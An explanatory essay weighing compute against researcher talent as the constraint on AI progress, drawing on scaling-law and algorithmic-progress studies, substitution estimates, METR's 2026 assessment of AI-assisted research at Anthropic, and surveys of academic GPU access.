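The best-known argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a wide margin. Researchers usually plan as if the computation available to them were constant. Building human knowledge of a problem into the program then looks like one of the few ways to improve it, and this does help over the length of a typical project. But computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it soon have far more available.

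Sutton's argument is advice about which methods to work on, and it doesn't show that compute is developers' main constraint. Someone still has to find a general method that improves with scale. Cheaper computation, the cause Sutton named, has also become less important, because most of the recent growth in training compute comes from higher spending.

In its 2024 study of compute trends, Epoch AI called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities and estimated that larger scale had produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. The third left for everything else is still a large share. Compute may also predict capabilities well without being their main cause, because the developers with the most chips tend to have the most researchers and the newest methods as well, and all of these have grown together.

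Developers' spending is more direct evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are still increasing their spending on compute several-fold a year, which would be odd if they expected better returns from something else. But some of that money pays for answering users, so the spending shows that compute is scarce but doesn't show that the shortage is holding back research.

GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found a better use for compute in reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Judging by the available estimates, the largest training runs did not grow faster in that period than before. The change in method therefore seems to have more than doubled the pace of improvement,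 although reasoning models also use more compute for each answer.

### How much compute better methods save

The effect of compute on a training run is well established when the method is fixed. Under the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a developer with ten times the compute who splits it well between parameters and data removes about a third of the loss that increasing both could remove.

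A better training method can improve a model without extra chips. Researchers express its value as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 1e21 FLOP to reach the loss that an old one reaches with 3e21, the gain is threefold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The total efficiency gain was about 22,000-fold, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, while training compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude. By this count, compute accounts for a little over 60% of the combined growth, close to Epoch AI's two-thirds.

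*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that better methods don't give small developers the equivalent of eight times as much compute every two years. If everyone benefited equally from better methods, even a university that never bought another chip would see gains of that size, and a shortage of compute would matter less and less.

They first trained small transformers with and without several well-known improvements, such as newer optimisers and better ways to encode each token's position, and measured the compute each version took to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. The baseline was an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before transformers. Moving from the LSTM to a transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would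 have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (twofold), better data (threefold) and better tokenisers (1.6-fold) brought the total to 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared networks of different sizes. With an easy loss target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. With a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. This happens because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) for the old method and as C^(−q) for the new one, the gain from switching is

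f(C) = k × C^(1 − p/q)

where C is the compute the old method would have used and k is a constant. When p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every budget. When q is a quarter larger than p, the exponent is 0.2, and every hundredfold increase in compute makes the gain 2.5 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they took as the budget of a typical notable model in 2023. The shares in the table are fractions of the logarithm of the total gain.

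| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's split between size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes help more at larger budgets, and they make up 88% of the total gain. At a budget of 1e16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. Ten years of Moore's law would give 32-fold, so researchers with very small budgets may have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

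These totals are rough. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the largest transformer in the experiments (29 million parameters) would take about 1e17 FLOP to train, so the table extrapolates over a factor of roughly 100,000. Extrapolating from small language models misled Kaplan and colleagues, and here a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the 352 considerably. Engineers have also spent years learning to scale transformers well and much less time on LSTMs, which might do better with the same attention. Even the total of 3,360 leaves a 6.5-fold gap, which might come from data selection, tokenisers or many small improvements that nobody has counted.

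Ho and colleagues looked for changing exponents in their data and judged the effect negligible. But newer models nearly always used more compute, so it is hard to distinguish gains that come with scale from gains that come with time in historical data. Controlled experiments avoid this problem. They provide good evidence that the value of better methods depends on scale, but much weaker evidence of how strongly it does.

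Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer on ever larger budgets and nobody invents anything new. Their efficiency would still improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger budget. The gain over an ordinary transformer would stay at twofold, a growth rate of zero. This affects every forecast that assumes steady progress in methods, because a developer whose budget stays the same may see no improvement even if methods are estimated to improve threefold a year.

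### Do better methods need large experiments?

If most of the benefit of new methods comes at large scale, a shortage of compute both makes a developer's training runs smaller and reduces what the developer gains from other people's discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that shortages of energy or chips, or regulation that limits compute, could also slow progress in methods.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two simple formulas. The usual one is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. In that case, doubling either one doubles the result. The paper contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

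capability = min(A, T) × T

With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Doubling T raises capability to 400, while doubling A leaves it at 100 because the developer has too little compute to use the better methods.

The same paper suggests that the dependence on scale may be partly a choice. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because they expected budgets to grow. If budgets stopped growing, they could look for methods that improve a model at a fixed size. Kim and colleagues have already done something similar with data, treating text as fixed and compute as plentiful, and found ways to get the effect of several times as much text.

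Finding a method can also take much less compute than using it fully, as it did with the original transformer. Recognising which new ideas are worth a large run may be harder. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement may look modest in small tests, or even make a small model worse, and still be valuable at full size. A team that can run only small tests would discard it.

Careful work replaced a lot of compute in the correction of Kaplan's scaling law. DeepMind made the correction with models of up to 16 billion parameters, but Porian and colleagues later got nearly the same result from models with fewer than a billion by tuning the settings carefully. However, they already knew that the earlier answer was wrong, which makes the mistake easier to find.

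### Can researchers replace compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how readily laboratories substitute between compute and researchers. They used 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

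The value of σ matters most when only one input grows. Suppose the standard formula weights researchers and compute equally, and a laboratory gets a hundred times as many researchers but no new chips. Its research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more researchers can't raise it beyond double.

Whitfill and Wu found support for both kinds of answer in their data. When they used total research compute, they estimated σ at 2.6. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories had responded by using far more of it per researcher. They then assumed that the relevant input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of those experiments had risen faster than wages. Under this assumption, σ was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

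The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the estimates, but if the ratio changed over the years, both could be wrong, the second badly so. The second version also assumes that teams get no better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If they do get better, they can run more useful experiments with the same chips.

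Compute certainly constrains research at a leading laboratory, but nobody has shown that it matters more than the number and skill of the researchers. In August 2026, for example, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis declared in *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and blamed both departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute. DeepMind was hardly short of chips, since Epoch AI estimated that its computing power at the end of 2025 was second only to OpenAI's. The verdict looked premature two months later, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon.

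### Evidence from 2026

AI systems now do some of the research themselves, so laboratories can add a kind of labour without hiring anyone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the effect at Anthropic. Its staff reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the results:

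- Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.
- METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.
- Its tentative estimate was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.
- It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

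The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply well to messier work. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

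If METR is right, a laboratory's progress can accelerate without a matching acceleration in its training runs. That counts against the strictest view, in which research advances only as fast as the largest models grow. It is weaker evidence that compute no longer limits research, because AI assistants run on chips too. Whitfill and Wu account for this in their model by adding to the human staff the number of AI researchers that a laboratory's inference compute can run. A company that uses AI in this way is turning compute into labour, which makes it harder to say whether talent or compute matters more. Anthropic has been buying compute very quickly.

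Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research. The threshold applies only if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI doing the research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic therefore has to separate these causes to know whether its rule applies.

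Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up overall and attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organisational investment. That supports the case that compute is the main constraint, although "organisational investment" presumably includes people.

By the end of November the emphasis had changed. DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to build their successors had been a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The two statements can both be true, since the October account concerned Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released in five weeks, while Kavukcuoglu was describing the whole series. But either statement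 alone gives a very different idea of what drove the gains.

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue that outsiders can't resolve this while companies keep their training compute secret. Progress in methods is usually measured as the improvement that compute does not explain, so any error in the compute estimate becomes an error in the estimate of progress. If a model took ten times as much compute as outsiders believe, they would credit that factor of ten to better methods, which is more than two years of progress at the eight-month halving rate. Many compute estimates for recent models could be wrong by that much.

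### What researchers said they lacked

Few people had asked AI researchers directly until the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed them in June and July 2022. Musser, Gelles and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the methods in more detail.

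CSET surveyed people in the United States who had published in one of 20 leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, or who worked on AI in industry. It found email addresses for about 31,000 people and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, a response rate of less than 2%. Two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics and 29% from industry.

The table compares talent with compute and data. In the last two rows, "talent" means the number of researchers in the field.

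| Question | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant recent project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First thing they would spend on if their budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress over the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive progress over the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

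Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. They had the most faith in better algorithms, which 53% strongly agreed would drive progress over the next decade. Academics paid less for compute than people in industry but reported using about as many GPU-hours, perhaps on slower chips.

Some of these answers are weaker evidence against compute being the main constraint than they seem. Almost anyone would say that skill was important to their best work, so the 90% figure doesn't show that a lack of skill held respondents back. The question about a doubled budget is better evidence because it forces a choice, and about half still chose to hire people. Researchers also pick projects that suit their resources, so those who avoid projects they lack the chips for may not report compute as an obstacle. One respondent described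 deliberately choosing problems that a lack of compute would not block.

Respondents who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and academics among them worried most of all. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute limited progress on large general-purpose models, but think this affected only a small minority of researchers. They also warn that if a government offered compute to everyone, heavy users might take it up first, which could widen existing gaps. When respondents chose useful kinds of government help from a list, 325 picked grants and 268 picked compute.

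That minority has since grown. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, at eight leading conferences. These rose from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024. CSET's survey is good evidence about the field just before that change but a poor guide to it in 2026.

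### Academic access to chips

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at three out of five or lower. The sample is small and was recruited through social media and word of mouth, so people with complaints may be over-represented.

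Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what such hardware can do. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had trained it in three days on 64 GPUs. With default settings, four A100s would need 41 days. After trying many combinations of memory-saving and speed-up techniques, they got this down to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 for the original training run. Here, too, engineering effort made up for some of the missing compute. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would still take the same four chips 170 days.

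Even at full speed, four A100s can perform only about 1.9e21 FLOP in 18 days. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took more than 160 times as much, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 500,000 times as much. No plausible improvement in technique would close a gap of that size, so compute does determine who can train the largest models.

More recent papers also report modest hardware. Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024, and those with usable information reported a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. They also surveyed 229 first authors and were able to compare 140 of the answers with the published papers. In 46% of those cases, the project had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments that were left out. Published figures therefore understate how many GPUs a project needs.

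Yet academics led far more of this research than companies did. In the wider set of papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 4,851 had senior authors at universities and 1,425 had senior authors in industry. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, while almost half dealt with using finished models. Much of this work depends on models that others trained and released, most often Meta's Llama.

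Papers from institutions with more computing power tended to attract more citations, but these institutions are also better known and have better-connected staff, which may account for some of the difference. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from papers at leading language-processing conferences.

Companies, however, produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Epoch AI's criteria favour expensive models, which exaggerates the gap between companies and academia. Still, compute seems to limit which questions academics can study much more than how much research they do.

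Many university groups avoid any experiment that involves pretraining because they assume they can't afford it, even though they are well suited to running controlled comparisons. This can leave important claims unchecked. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to the way it learns by comparing pictures with captions. Controlled experiments later showed that this mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues say the correction took three years and argue that the field settled on one approach too early.
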